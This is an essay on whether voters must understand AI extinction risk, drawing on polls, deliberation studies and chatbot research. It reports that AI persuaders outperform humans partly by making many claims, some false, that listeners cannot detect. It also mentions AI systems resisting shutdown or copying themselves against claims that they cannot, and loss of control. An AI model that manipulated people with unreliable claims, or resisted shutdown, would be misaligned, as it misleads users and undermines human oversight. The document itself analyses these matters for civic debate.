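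A lasting tyranny would be a catastrophe even if nobody died, so the danger that a few people will use AI to seize power belongs on any sensible list of risks. But no study can show whether it would be worse than extinction. Some people would rather be dead than live under a permanent dictatorship, and others think there is hope as long as anyone is alive. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls end-of-the-world scenarios absurd but insists that AI already does harm and poses many real risks. His advice depends more on how likely each outcome is than on which would be worse. Someone who thinks dystopia ten times as likely as extinction could sensibly study it first, even if she considers extinction five times as bad.

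The previous section compared the lives that would be lost because of a one-year pause in AI development with those it might save, but counted only people now alive. Counting future people can change the result enormously. Suppose a voter thinks that extinction would also prevent a thousand future lives for each one it ended, and that these count equally. The pause would then need to cut the risk by only about a thousandth as much as before for the lives saved to equal the lives lost. Another voter may reply that nobody suffers from never having been born. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, and both positions have careful defenders.

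People also disagree about how much risk a given benefit is worth. A man with an incurable disease might accept a fairly large chance of disaster for faster medical research, while the healthy mother of a small child might not. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz agrees that some people have a larger appetite for risk than others, but points out that those who carry most of the risk of AI do not make the decisions. That makes the question one of fairness rather than taste, because being willing to take a risk does not entitle a person to impose it on others.

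Liberty is at stake on both sides. An essay in the magazine New Humanist warns that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and may later wonder why they panicked. It mentions Peter Thiel, an early critic of fear-driven regulation, who has invested in several AI companies and so has an interest in making this argument. Better evidence than Thiel's word comes from the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Congress took about six weeks to pass the Patriot Act, which greatly widened the government's surveillance powers.

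If fear leads to bad government, informing citizens about catastrophic risk could do harm. This is a reason to teach them about the dangers of the remedies too, but hardly a reason to keep quiet, because emergency powers are most tempting when an emergency takes people by surprise. So far, at least in the United States, fear of extinction has led to a voluntary accord and not to tyranny. The essay suggests that democratic laws should be open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible, and it criticises the European Union's AI Act for having no clauses that would make parts of it expire. A citizen who knows this can ask when any proposed restriction will end.

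### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The fiercest dispute is about whether to discuss extinction while AI is already harming people. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A committee of Britain's House of Lords thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, also complains on behalf of poorer countries that people in rich ones try to reduce future suffering while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering". In autumn 2026 Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* called apocalyptic fantasies a useful distraction for anyone who opposes proven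 ways of dealing with a disruptive technology.

Part of this is a testable claim about psychology. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in a consistent New York Times style.

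Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

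| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

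If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the changes should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly misses the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. The one clear result is in the opposite direction. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of immediate harm. In the third, every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, including the people who had just read five headlines about the end of humanity.

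The simple version of the distraction claim looks false, but the experiments couldn't test every version. Participants read five headlines once, whereas in the autumn of 2026 warnings of extinction were in the news for weeks. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, but a senator who uses an afternoon to work on extinction can't use it to work on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the results leave open how talk of extinction affects institutions' agendas, research funding and regulators' attention.

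In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus makes another complaint, which the experiments don't address. He argues that the people who warned most loudly oversold the technology and so made the companies that build it far more powerful than they deserve to be. He may be right, though it is hard to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of products that people pay for.

Present and future harms may also be less separate than the dispute suggests. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage AI does today could make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer believe any news would probably handle a pandemic badly. A voter who accepts this argument has less reason to think that studying misinformation takes time away from understanding catastrophic risks. She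 still has to decide how to divide her time, and the experiments can't settle that question.

### One sentence in four versions

Requiring citizens to know that AI could cause human extinction implies that the chance is big enough to warrant their attention, and people with different values will set that threshold in different places. The claim looks purely factual, but "could" covers any chance above zero. An asteroid could also cause human extinction, and hardly anyone thinks that voters have a duty to study asteroids.

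The estimates don't help much. The Irish Times reports that nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. Another study, of 89 people with good forecasting records and other experts, put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. The figures concern different outcomes and dates, and both are compatible with the sentence.

There are at least four ways to rewrite it without taking a side on values. The table illustrates them with the Senate candidates from the previous section. Ruiz wants compulsory tests for powerful AI systems, and Novak doesn't.

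| Method | What the sentence might become |
|---|---|
| Tie it to the citizen's own aims | To a mother: "If Ruiz's tests work, your children are a little less likely to die in an AI catastrophe." To a man who thinks only of his retirement: "AI might kill you before you can draw your pension." |
| State it conditionally | "If you care about everyone now alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million deaths on average. If you also count people who would never be born, the loss is far greater." |
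| Teach the dispute | "Some experts think AI could kill everyone, and others find the idea absurd. People also disagree about whether preventing future lives is a loss, and about how much medical progress to give up for safety." |
| Let citizens draft it | "Some experts fear that AI could kill everyone. Of the 100 of us, 70 thought that every voter should know this, and 30 thought surveillance and lost jobs more important." |

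### Each citizen's own aims

Alvin Goldman proposed the best-known version of the first method in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999). *What Should the Voter Know?* (Baurmann and Brennan 2009) explains it before criticising it. (This is the economist Geoffrey Brennan, not the Jason Brennan of the competence principle.) Goldman's *core voter question* is which of two candidates would, if elected, bring about the better set of outcomes from the voter's own point of view. The outcomes might include the crime rate, the cost of living and the state of the environment, and each voter ranks the possible combinations as she likes. A voter who knows the answer has core knowledge, and other political facts are valuable only if they help her find it. If all voters had core knowledge in a two-candidate race, the majority would get the outcomes it preferred.

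Goldman's standard doesn't judge voters' aims, so a voter who wants fast growth at almost any risk can be just as competent as one who wants a ban. The libertarian essay *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* also favours a standard of voter knowledge that doesn't mark people down for disagreeing with whoever sets it.

Baurmann and Brennan doubt that voters can answer Goldman's question, because nobody knows at the start of a term what problems will come up, or even what they will want done about them. They think voters do better to ask how a candidate makes decisions and for what reasons. This is good advice about AI, because nobody in 2026 can say what AI systems will be doing in 2030, but a voter can find out whether a candidate changes his mind when the evidence changes, and whose interests he considers. She would then need to learn fewer facts about AI and more about the people who want to regulate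 it, although she would still need some facts about AI to judge whether a candidate's reasons are good.

They also question whether people vote to get outcomes at all. Since one vote almost never decides an election, they suggest that voting may be more like cheering at a football match. Many Germans, for example, seem to have voted for Chancellor Gerhard Schröder to applaud his refusal to join the Iraq war, whatever they thought of him as a future leader. If so, what a voter needs to know depends on what she wants to express. This may describe voters correctly, but it is a weak guide to what they owe each other, because people who vote to cheer still collectively choose a government that others have to live under.

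The most serious objection to the method is that it tailors what people must learn to their own aims, while most of the reasons for the duty concern other people. A man whose only aim is to enjoy the next five years could answer Goldman's question perfectly while helping to impose a deadly risk on families in Nairobi. People also do not always have settled aims before they start learning. A woman who has never wondered whether future generations matter has no view on it by which to rank the outcomes, and a list tailored to her present aims would give her no reason to form one.

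### Facts with an "if"

The conditional method leaves the values to the reader and the facts to the writer. This fits a point that Douglas (2021), in *The Rightful Place of Science*, takes from a long tradition in philosophy: descriptions alone cannot establish what people ought to do without a value. An expert who says that the risk of extinction is 5% and so development must stop assumes a value without stating it. Putting that value in an "if" clause lets readers see it and reject it.

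A leaflet that contained only the two conditionals in the table would push readers towards caution, even though the arithmetic in each is correct. A fair leaflet would also tell them that if they care mostly about people who are ill today, a long delay may do more harm than good. But there are endless possible values, such as caring only about left-handed people, and any leaflet has to leave most of them out. Choosing which conditionals to include therefore requires a judgement about which values are reasonable.

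The other difficulty concerns the facts. Many twentieth-century philosophers of science defended what Douglas calls the *value-free ideal*, which holds that moral and political values may influence which questions scientists study, but not their judgment of whether the evidence supports an answer. Richard Rudner objected in 1953 that evidence is never complete, so a scientist has to decide when it is good enough, and that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We want far more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Douglas is among the ideal's leading critics today.

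The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. This works well for weather forecasters, who have thousands of past forecasts to check. With AI, even the probability depends on choices. The 1% in the conditional sentence is an illustration, and anyone who replaces it with an expert estimate has to choose between surveys that gave very different answers. A writer who fears complacency may choose the survey with the highest figures, while one who fears panic may choose the lowest. Giving a range and saying who produced each end reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

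### The dispute as part of the lesson

The list of what citizens should understand can include disagreements about values. A citizen would then learn that people disagree about future generations, risk and liberty, and roughly why, without having to decide who is right. A good teacher handles abortion or assisted dying this way, expecting pupils to be able to state each side's reasons but not grading the conclusions they reach.

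It also helps people understand the facts. Suppose a voter hears one expert call for a pause and another oppose it. Both experts might put the chance of extinction at 2%, and differ because one gives great weight to unborn generations and the other thinks constantly of her sick brother. A voter who doesn't know this may assume that one of them is wrong about the technology, and wait for research to settle a disagreement about values, which research can't do.

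Someone still has to decide which disputes to include. A few people hold that it would be no loss if more intelligent machines replaced humanity. A fair account of the debate might mention their view but shouldn't give it equal weight. It also shouldn't present a dispute over facts as a dispute over values. If a company claims that its system can't copy itself, and tests show that it can, teaching this as a difference of outlook is worse than not teaching it at all.

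Even the choice of which sides to present is open to dispute. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the real objection to extinction warnings is to their framing rather than their numbers. On this view, the AI industry has set the terms of debate, and optimists and pessimists both assume the technology is enormously powerful. The linguist Emily Bender complains that the news treats industry insiders as the experts and puts their critics in a "sceptics box". A lesson that covered only whether extinction is 1% or 20% likely would repeat the mistake she describes. It should also explain that some critics reject the question and would rather discuss other issues, including who profits from the technology and who loses by it.

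A voter needs only the gist of the ethics of future generations, as she does of the technology. Half an hour is enough to learn that some people count unborn generations and others don't, and to see how much that choice changes the result. A full course would exceed any reasonable limit on what a voter must do.

### A draft by citizens

Bøyum's remark that voters have no expert community apart from the people suggests another way to set the content, which is to ask the people. A *mini-public* is a group of citizens chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and report. Goldman liked a version of this idea, in which a representative sample of citizens would spend several days debating the issues with the candidates and then publish their opinions for everyone else. A mini-public on AI could have the more modest task of reporting what it thinks a voter should know, without saying how to vote.

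Such a group would include people who have lost jobs, people who run small firms, religious people and atheists, in roughly the same proportions as the population. They would be harder to accuse of pushing one ideology than a committee of AI researchers or philosophers would be. They could also notice what experts forget, as the Kenyan poultry customers did in the previous section. Actual mini-publics provide some evidence on whether ordinary people can do this well.

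But if 70 out of 100 members want extinction on the list, the other 30 still reasonably disagree, which is why the version in the table also reports the minority view. The organisers also have a lot of influence because they choose the witnesses and write the brief. If they invited only Hinton and people who share his fears, the members would probably draft a frightening sentence, even if the lottery had picked them fairly. The members also wouldn't include people from other countries or future generations.

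The mini-public therefore works best as a check on the other methods. Experts could supply the facts and if-then claims, someone could set out the disputes, and a randomly chosen group of citizens could cut whatever they found slanted or useless and add what was missing. People who distrusted the result could at least see who had changed what.

### How much neutrality is possible?

The philosopher John Rawls thought that free societies will always contain reasonable people with incompatible religions and moral philosophies, and he asked how they could still justify laws to one another. His answer was *public reason*, the idea that citizens deciding the most basic political questions should offer reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. For example, a believer may oppose superintelligence because she thinks that only God should create minds. An atheist wouldn't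 accept that reason, so she should also give him one that doesn't depend on her faith, such as the danger superintelligence poses to his life.

Most of what citizens would learn about the risks of AI doesn't depend on disputed values. Hardly anyone needs a particular religion or philosophy to see why it matters that AI might kill them, put them under a dictator or delay their medicine. The claim that extinction would be worst because it prevents trillions of happy lives is much more doubtful, since it depends on a theory that many careful people reject. Rawls held that each generation should save something for the people who will live after it, but he gave no view on whether we must make sure that such people exist. So the content may say that some people believe the claim about extinction, but it shouldn't assume that the claim is true.

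Rawls also wanted public reason to rely on science only where the science is uncontroversial. Stating as fact that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone fails this condition. But it is uncontroversial that Hinton calls such a figure reasonable, that LeCun rejects it, and that researchers' estimates vary widely in surveys. Citizens can agree on these facts while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

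Even content that passes Rawls's tests will affect how people vote. Rawls distinguished policies that aim to be neutral from policies that are neutral in their effects, and thought neutral effects were impossible in practice. If most people who learned about the risk of losing control of AI became more supportive of regulation, that wouldn't prove their lessons were biased, just as a fall in smoking after doctors' warnings wouldn't prove the warnings were biased. A better test is whether an honest opponent of regulation would accept the lessons as accurate and find her own best arguments in them.

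Some values must be assumed from the start, because without them there is no duty. Rawls thought that a democracy can't make its crucial decisions without a public "informed about pressing problems" (quoted by Bøyum), and anyone who agrees already believes that it matters whether those decisions are good. The duty to understand also assumes that other people's lives count for something. Otherwise nobody would owe it to others to find out whether AI might kill them. It assumes too that evidence should influence what people decide, and that other citizens are entitled to make up their own minds, which rules out frightening them with falsehoods even in a good cause.

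Someone who doesn't care whether strangers live or die would reject these assumptions. No version of the list could be neutral enough to satisfy him, and it doesn't need to be, because his indifference isn't a position in a reasonable disagreement. But the assumptions are minimal. They don't imply that a foreigner's life counts as much as a neighbour's, that the unborn count at all, or that safety matters more than growth. A woman who wants AI companies to move faster because they might help cure her dying brother shares all of them. If she knows what the companies might be risking, and for whom, and still wants them to hurry, she has met the duty as fully as an equally informed neighbour who wants them to stop.

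## Can ordinary people acquire this understanding?

Nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. If voters couldn't grasp how AI might cause a catastrophe even with ten free hours and a good teacher, it would be unfair to blame them for not grasping it. Pollsters have often asked Americans what they fear from AI, but much less often what they understand about it, so most of the evidence on whether ordinary people can understand these risks is indirect.

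### What Americans fear

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In mid-September 2026, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults a similar question for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) combines these groups in its headline, although believing that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity is very different from seeing a moderate risk. The 17% are also far more certain than Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate is 10%.

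For many people, believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction seems to have few consequences. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In it, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Only 2% did both, about one in thirteen of those who expected extinction. The title's "don't care" is too harsh, since someone can fear extinction and still put her rent first. But a person who had thought through what it means for extinction to be likely would probably rank AI higher, unless she had concluded that politicians can do nothing about it.

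Answers about policy depend on the options pollsters offer. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. When the Quinnipiac University Poll also offered a slowdown, 47% chose that, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Some of the 48% in the Politico poll may have chosen a pause because it offered nothing milder.

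General unease about AI has grown more slowly than the September headlines suggest. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier, a difference small enough to be chance. The survey took place before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the question covers everything from chatbots to job losses, so it is a weak measure of concern about catastrophic risk.

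### Worry without understanding

In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, surveyed people about what happens when they ask ChatGPT a question. Nearly half thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, and about a fifth thought it follows a prewritten script. Only a minority knew that it predicts words from patterns it has learned. The database answer is understandable, because ChatGPT can search the web. But people who believe it are thinking of AI as ordinary software, in which an employee can find and correct a bad entry, even though they may also be terrified of AI.

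In a March 2026 YouGov survey, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, about the same as the 41% of Americans overall. The industry's workers were also more likely to say they were not concerned (51% against 45%), because fewer of them were undecided. The question wasn't specifically about AI, and a person can work in technology without working on AI. Still, the figures don't support the idea that worry about extinction comes simply from unfamiliarity with technology, or that familiarity causes it.

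Politics seems to matter more. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this. Three years later the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups had seen the same progress in AI, so if people had responded only to that progress, conservatives would probably have become more concerned too. Perhaps liberals follow Bernie Sanders, who wants a ban, while conservatives follow President Trump, who has resisted one. Liberals may also have read more about the subject. The poll can't separate these explanations, but a voter who takes her level of alarm from her party hasn't understood the danger, even if her party is right.

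The partisan gap also depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 17% of people on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). People who didn't vote for either party's candidate in 2024 were the least likely to have a view on a pause. In the Politico poll, the share with no view was 13% on the left, 16% on the right and 22% overall, so it must have been considerably higher among the rest, most of whom presumably hadn't voted at all.

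An older survey is more encouraging. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts to rate 18 dangers separately for likelihood and damage. Voters rated the dangers as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, but both groups thought existential risks were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, and much more damaging. Voters who felt only a vague dread of AI would probably have rated every danger high on both scales. The comparison with experts is weak because only 120 of the 8,000 experts emailed took part. That doesn't affect the finding that voters could distinguish likelihood from damage, which citizens need to do to make sense of a small chance of an enormous loss.

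### An evening at Harvard

To find out whether people can learn about AI risk, researchers have to question them before and after they have had a chance to learn. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* does this with the audience of a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who works in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues. One was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore grasp human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

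About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after. Few were students, about half worked outside universities, and 15% had retired. Only one had never heard the argument that AI could threaten humanity's existence. They answered the AI Impacts question about extinction and permanent disempowerment by choosing one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Their answers assumed that companies carried on largely unimpeded.

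The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this overstates the change, since 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Of the other 35, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The share who felt very or completely confident in their answer rose from 17% to 28%. Nearly everyone already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

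The effect was greatest on people who had known least about the subject. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

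Before the event, people who knew little about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who knew a lot. Afterwards the newcomers' estimates were higher. Newcomers may have changed their estimates most because they had the most to learn, or because they had never heard the other side at length. If Yann LeCun had given the talk, their estimates might have moved just as far in the opposite direction.

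The study can't settle this because it has no control group, such as people who attended a different talk and answered the same questions twice. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study. The audience had chosen to come to an event with an alarming title, and some may have felt they ought to sound alarmed at the end of it. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the Harvard audience already agreed with the sentence about a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters polled on the same sentence in 2023.

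More importantly, nobody tested what the audience knew. Kestin and Soares point out that people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign that those people had really updated their beliefs. But persuasion can make people more confident without improving their understanding, and someone who learned that evening how widely experts disagree might reasonably have left less confident than she came. In the headline experiments described earlier, five short news items were enough to make people more worried about extinction, so an hour with an able advocate should be too. That worry doesn't show what the audience could explain afterwards. Three or four questions would have shown this, such as what would change if developers learned to control their systems perfectly.

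### Citizens with more time

Mini-publics give people much more than an hour. The best-known recent example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, met for seven long weekends in 2019 and 2020 and produced 149 proposals, many of them detailed. Most started with no special knowledge of climate policy. They spent roughly a hundred hours together, about as long as it would take to follow the main arguments about AI.

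Organisers have also tried this with AI. In early 2024 the Belgian government asked 60 randomly chosen residents to spend three weekends considering what the European Union should do about AI, and they agreed on a set of recommendations. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from four countries for an online *deliberative poll*, in which organisers survey people, let them discuss a subject with each other and with experts, and survey them again. They discussed how chatbots should behave, which is a very different question from whether AI could escape human control.

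Such panels show that people of all backgrounds can listen to experts, question them and write something sensible. They don't show that each member understood the subject, because a panel of 60 can produce a good report even if a dozen members do most of the thinking. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, notes that most citizens' assemblies have been European and about climate, and that the evaluation of citizen participation is still at an early stage.

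Members also learn under much better conditions than most citizens do. Organisers choose the witnesses, prepare the documents and usually pay members for their time. People may decline the invitation, and those with a sick parent or two jobs presumably decline most often. What a member achieves over seven weekends with this help is a poor guide to what Kevin Elliott's mother could have managed alone after work. But it does suggest that many people have the ability and lack the time and support.

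### Chatbots as teachers

An AI system might provide some of that support cheaply. It can answer basic questions at any hour, as often as someone asks them, and explain the same point in several ways. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. They found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had already asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs relevant to their choice. Most of them considered the answers accurate.

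The researchers, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then ran an experiment with 1,147 people. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each then researched two of these subjects, either with a chatbot or with a search engine, and rated the statements again. On the subjects they had researched, people came to believe true statements slightly more and false ones slightly less. The gap between their ratings of true and false statements widened by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, with practically no difference between the tools. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average and search engine users took 20.

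Chatbots taught people about as much as a search engine, a little faster. If they saved the same proportion of time on the risks of AI, a voter would need nine hours instead of ten, which would have made little difference to Elliott's mother. The gain in knowledge was also small, though people spent only nine minutes on each subject. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* acknowledges that the research covered one country, one election and short sessions with a handful of models. Newer models may teach better. The study also measured whether people agreed with true statements, which tests knowledge rather than understanding.

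After researching a subject, people in the experiment also agreed more with progressive views on it and less with conservative ones, whichever tool they used. This matters to anyone who wants lessons to be neutral. The facts on those four subjects may have favoured progressives, or the sources may have, and the change in people's views doesn't show which.

How much people learn from a chatbot seems to depend largely on the person. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of political conversations with AI systems, concludes that engagement and efficacy, a person's sense that she can understand politics and influence it, matter more than explanations. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. Its users mostly agreed that they had gained understanding, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. People with fairly low confidence in their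 political abilities were more likely to report a large gain than the most confident, which is promising because they most need help. But people who used chatbots daily also reported larger gains, which may only reflect that they like chatbots. The study did not test whether users had learned anything.

### Chatbots as persuaders

A series of persuasion experiments shows that people are bad at judging how much they have learned from a chatbot. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people held 18,978 written conversations, many with a partner who was trying to change their mind. The partners were AI systems, ordinary people, professional canvassers or elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who could prepare in advance and earn bonuses of up to £1,000. In the first experiment, people rated their support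 for a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The debaters moved these ratings by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more.

The AI systems won largely because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers forced an AI system to write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without this restriction and about 12 with it. A partner's persuasiveness depended closely on the number of claims they made, and less on the number of accurate ones.

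Listeners' sense that a partner had made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of the partner's claims that were false. False claims were also associated with a feeling of having learned a lot, as strongly as true ones were. So feeling well informed about the risks of AI after talking to a chatbot is very weak evidence of being well informed.

These results seem to clash with those of Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people learned no less from a chatbot instructed to be persuasive. But their participants were looking things up, often on subjects with settled facts, and the researchers mainly measured belief in particular statements. Hackenburg's participants discussed whether to adopt a policy, with newer systems instructed to win them over. A voter may be in either situation without knowing it. She is looking something up when she asks how developers train AI, but if she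 asks whether Congress should pass a licensing bill, the answer depends heavily on the system's instructions, which she can't see.

Those instructions come from companies with a clear conflict of interest when the subject is whether to restrain AI developers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but many of them presumably use those companies' chatbots without hesitation.

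Even a chatbot without an agenda makes mistakes. Zuckerman describes a test in which public broadcasters checked how well AI systems answer questions about the news and found significant problems in 45% of the answers. Most of these were missing or misleading attributions, which don't necessarily make an answer false, but 20% of answers contained outdated information or serious fabrications. This can be consistent with the finding that people learn from chatbots, because the basic facts about climate change don't change from week to week. Understanding the risks of AI requires both stable facts like these and current news. A chatbot can probably explain why a system might resist being switched off, but it is less reliable on what happened at OpenAI last month or which version of a bill is before the Senate.

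A chatbot could also summarise the whole debate about AI, as Reber hopes such systems will one day do for election campaigns. But he notes that we know much better how to judge a translation than a summary of a political argument. A voter who doesn't already know the arguments can't tell what a summary has left out.

People have some defences against AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that participants who read a short warning before talking to a system that tried to change their beliefs were better protected than those who read nothing. Knowing about the subject also seems to help slightly. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew relatively more. A citizen can also ask for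 short answers and for the best case against what she has just read, and put the same question to a rival company's system.

Time also protects people against persuasion. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about a system that people consult every day. It should also concern teachers, because what people learn about the risks of AI may fade in much the same way unless they return to it.

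### Which levels can people reach?

Most Americans have probably reached the lowest of the four levels, awareness. In September 2026, 69% of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Some may have exaggerated to sound informed. Awareness also includes knowing that other experts reject the fear, and the 17% who expect AI to destroy humanity may not have known that.

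It is much harder to say how many people are oriented, the level of understanding a voter needs. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, 33% chose autonomous AI agents, and only 12% offered no opinion. Most people can therefore tell misuse from loss of control when an interviewer names both. The poll doesn't show whether they could name these dangers unprompted or say which remedy suits each. The answers about ChatGPT suggest that many would struggle with how developers make AI, but that is a single fact that takes five minutes to explain, and no evidence here suggests that ordinary adults can't learn it.

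The citizens' panels make it plausible that many people could follow the main arguments, given a hundred hours and good witnesses. Very few voters will ever have both, but they don't need them. Technical competence takes years of training, and no poll or panel shows whether ordinary people could acquire it.

A proper test of orientation would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could pick a thousand adults at random and pay them all, so that people with little time or interest also took part. Half would spend ten hours learning about the risks of AI, using material that allies of both Hinton and LeCun accepted as fair, and half would spend the same time on another subject, such as water policy. Everyone would then read about an unfamiliar incident and say which danger it illustrated, whether shutting down the system had solved the problem, and what a critic of their own view would reply.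 The researchers would test them again after six months. They could also give some of the first group a chatbot as a tutor, to see whether it taught them to answer such questions or only made them feel that they could.

If most people did badly even then, the duty would shrink but wouldn't disappear. A bus driver who had honestly put in his ten hours and still confused misuse with loss of control would have done all anyone could ask of him, and the people who wrote the lessons would have to explain why they hadn't worked.

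## What do others owe citizens, and may the duty be enforced?

A bus driver with ten free hours can learn about the risks of AI only if somebody has investigated them and explained the results in words he can follow. If a company hides a failed safety test, he cannot learn about it by reading. What anyone can fairly demand of him therefore depends on what companies, governments, experts and journalists have done first.

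### A right to be well informed

The philosopher Rubén Marciel (2023), in *On citizens' right to information*, argues that citizens have a moral right to the information they need to make political decisions. He offers four possible grounds for it:

1. *The citizen's own interest.* She needs accurate news to see which political option is best for her.
2. *Her fellow citizens' interest.* They have to live with the policies she supports, and they have little influence over her choice.
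3. *The right to live in a democracy.* An uninformed public may fall for leaders who dismantle it.
4. *The rights to vote and to protest.* If she had no fair chance to learn about her options, her choice isn't fully her own.

The second ground is also why Bøyum thinks voters owe each other an effort to learn. If a citizen's neighbours can demand that she educate herself because her vote affects them, they also have a reason to make sure she can. Marciel's right guarantees only a fair chance to become informed, which she may still waste. But he thinks an uninformed vote has a very different value if the voter never had that chance.

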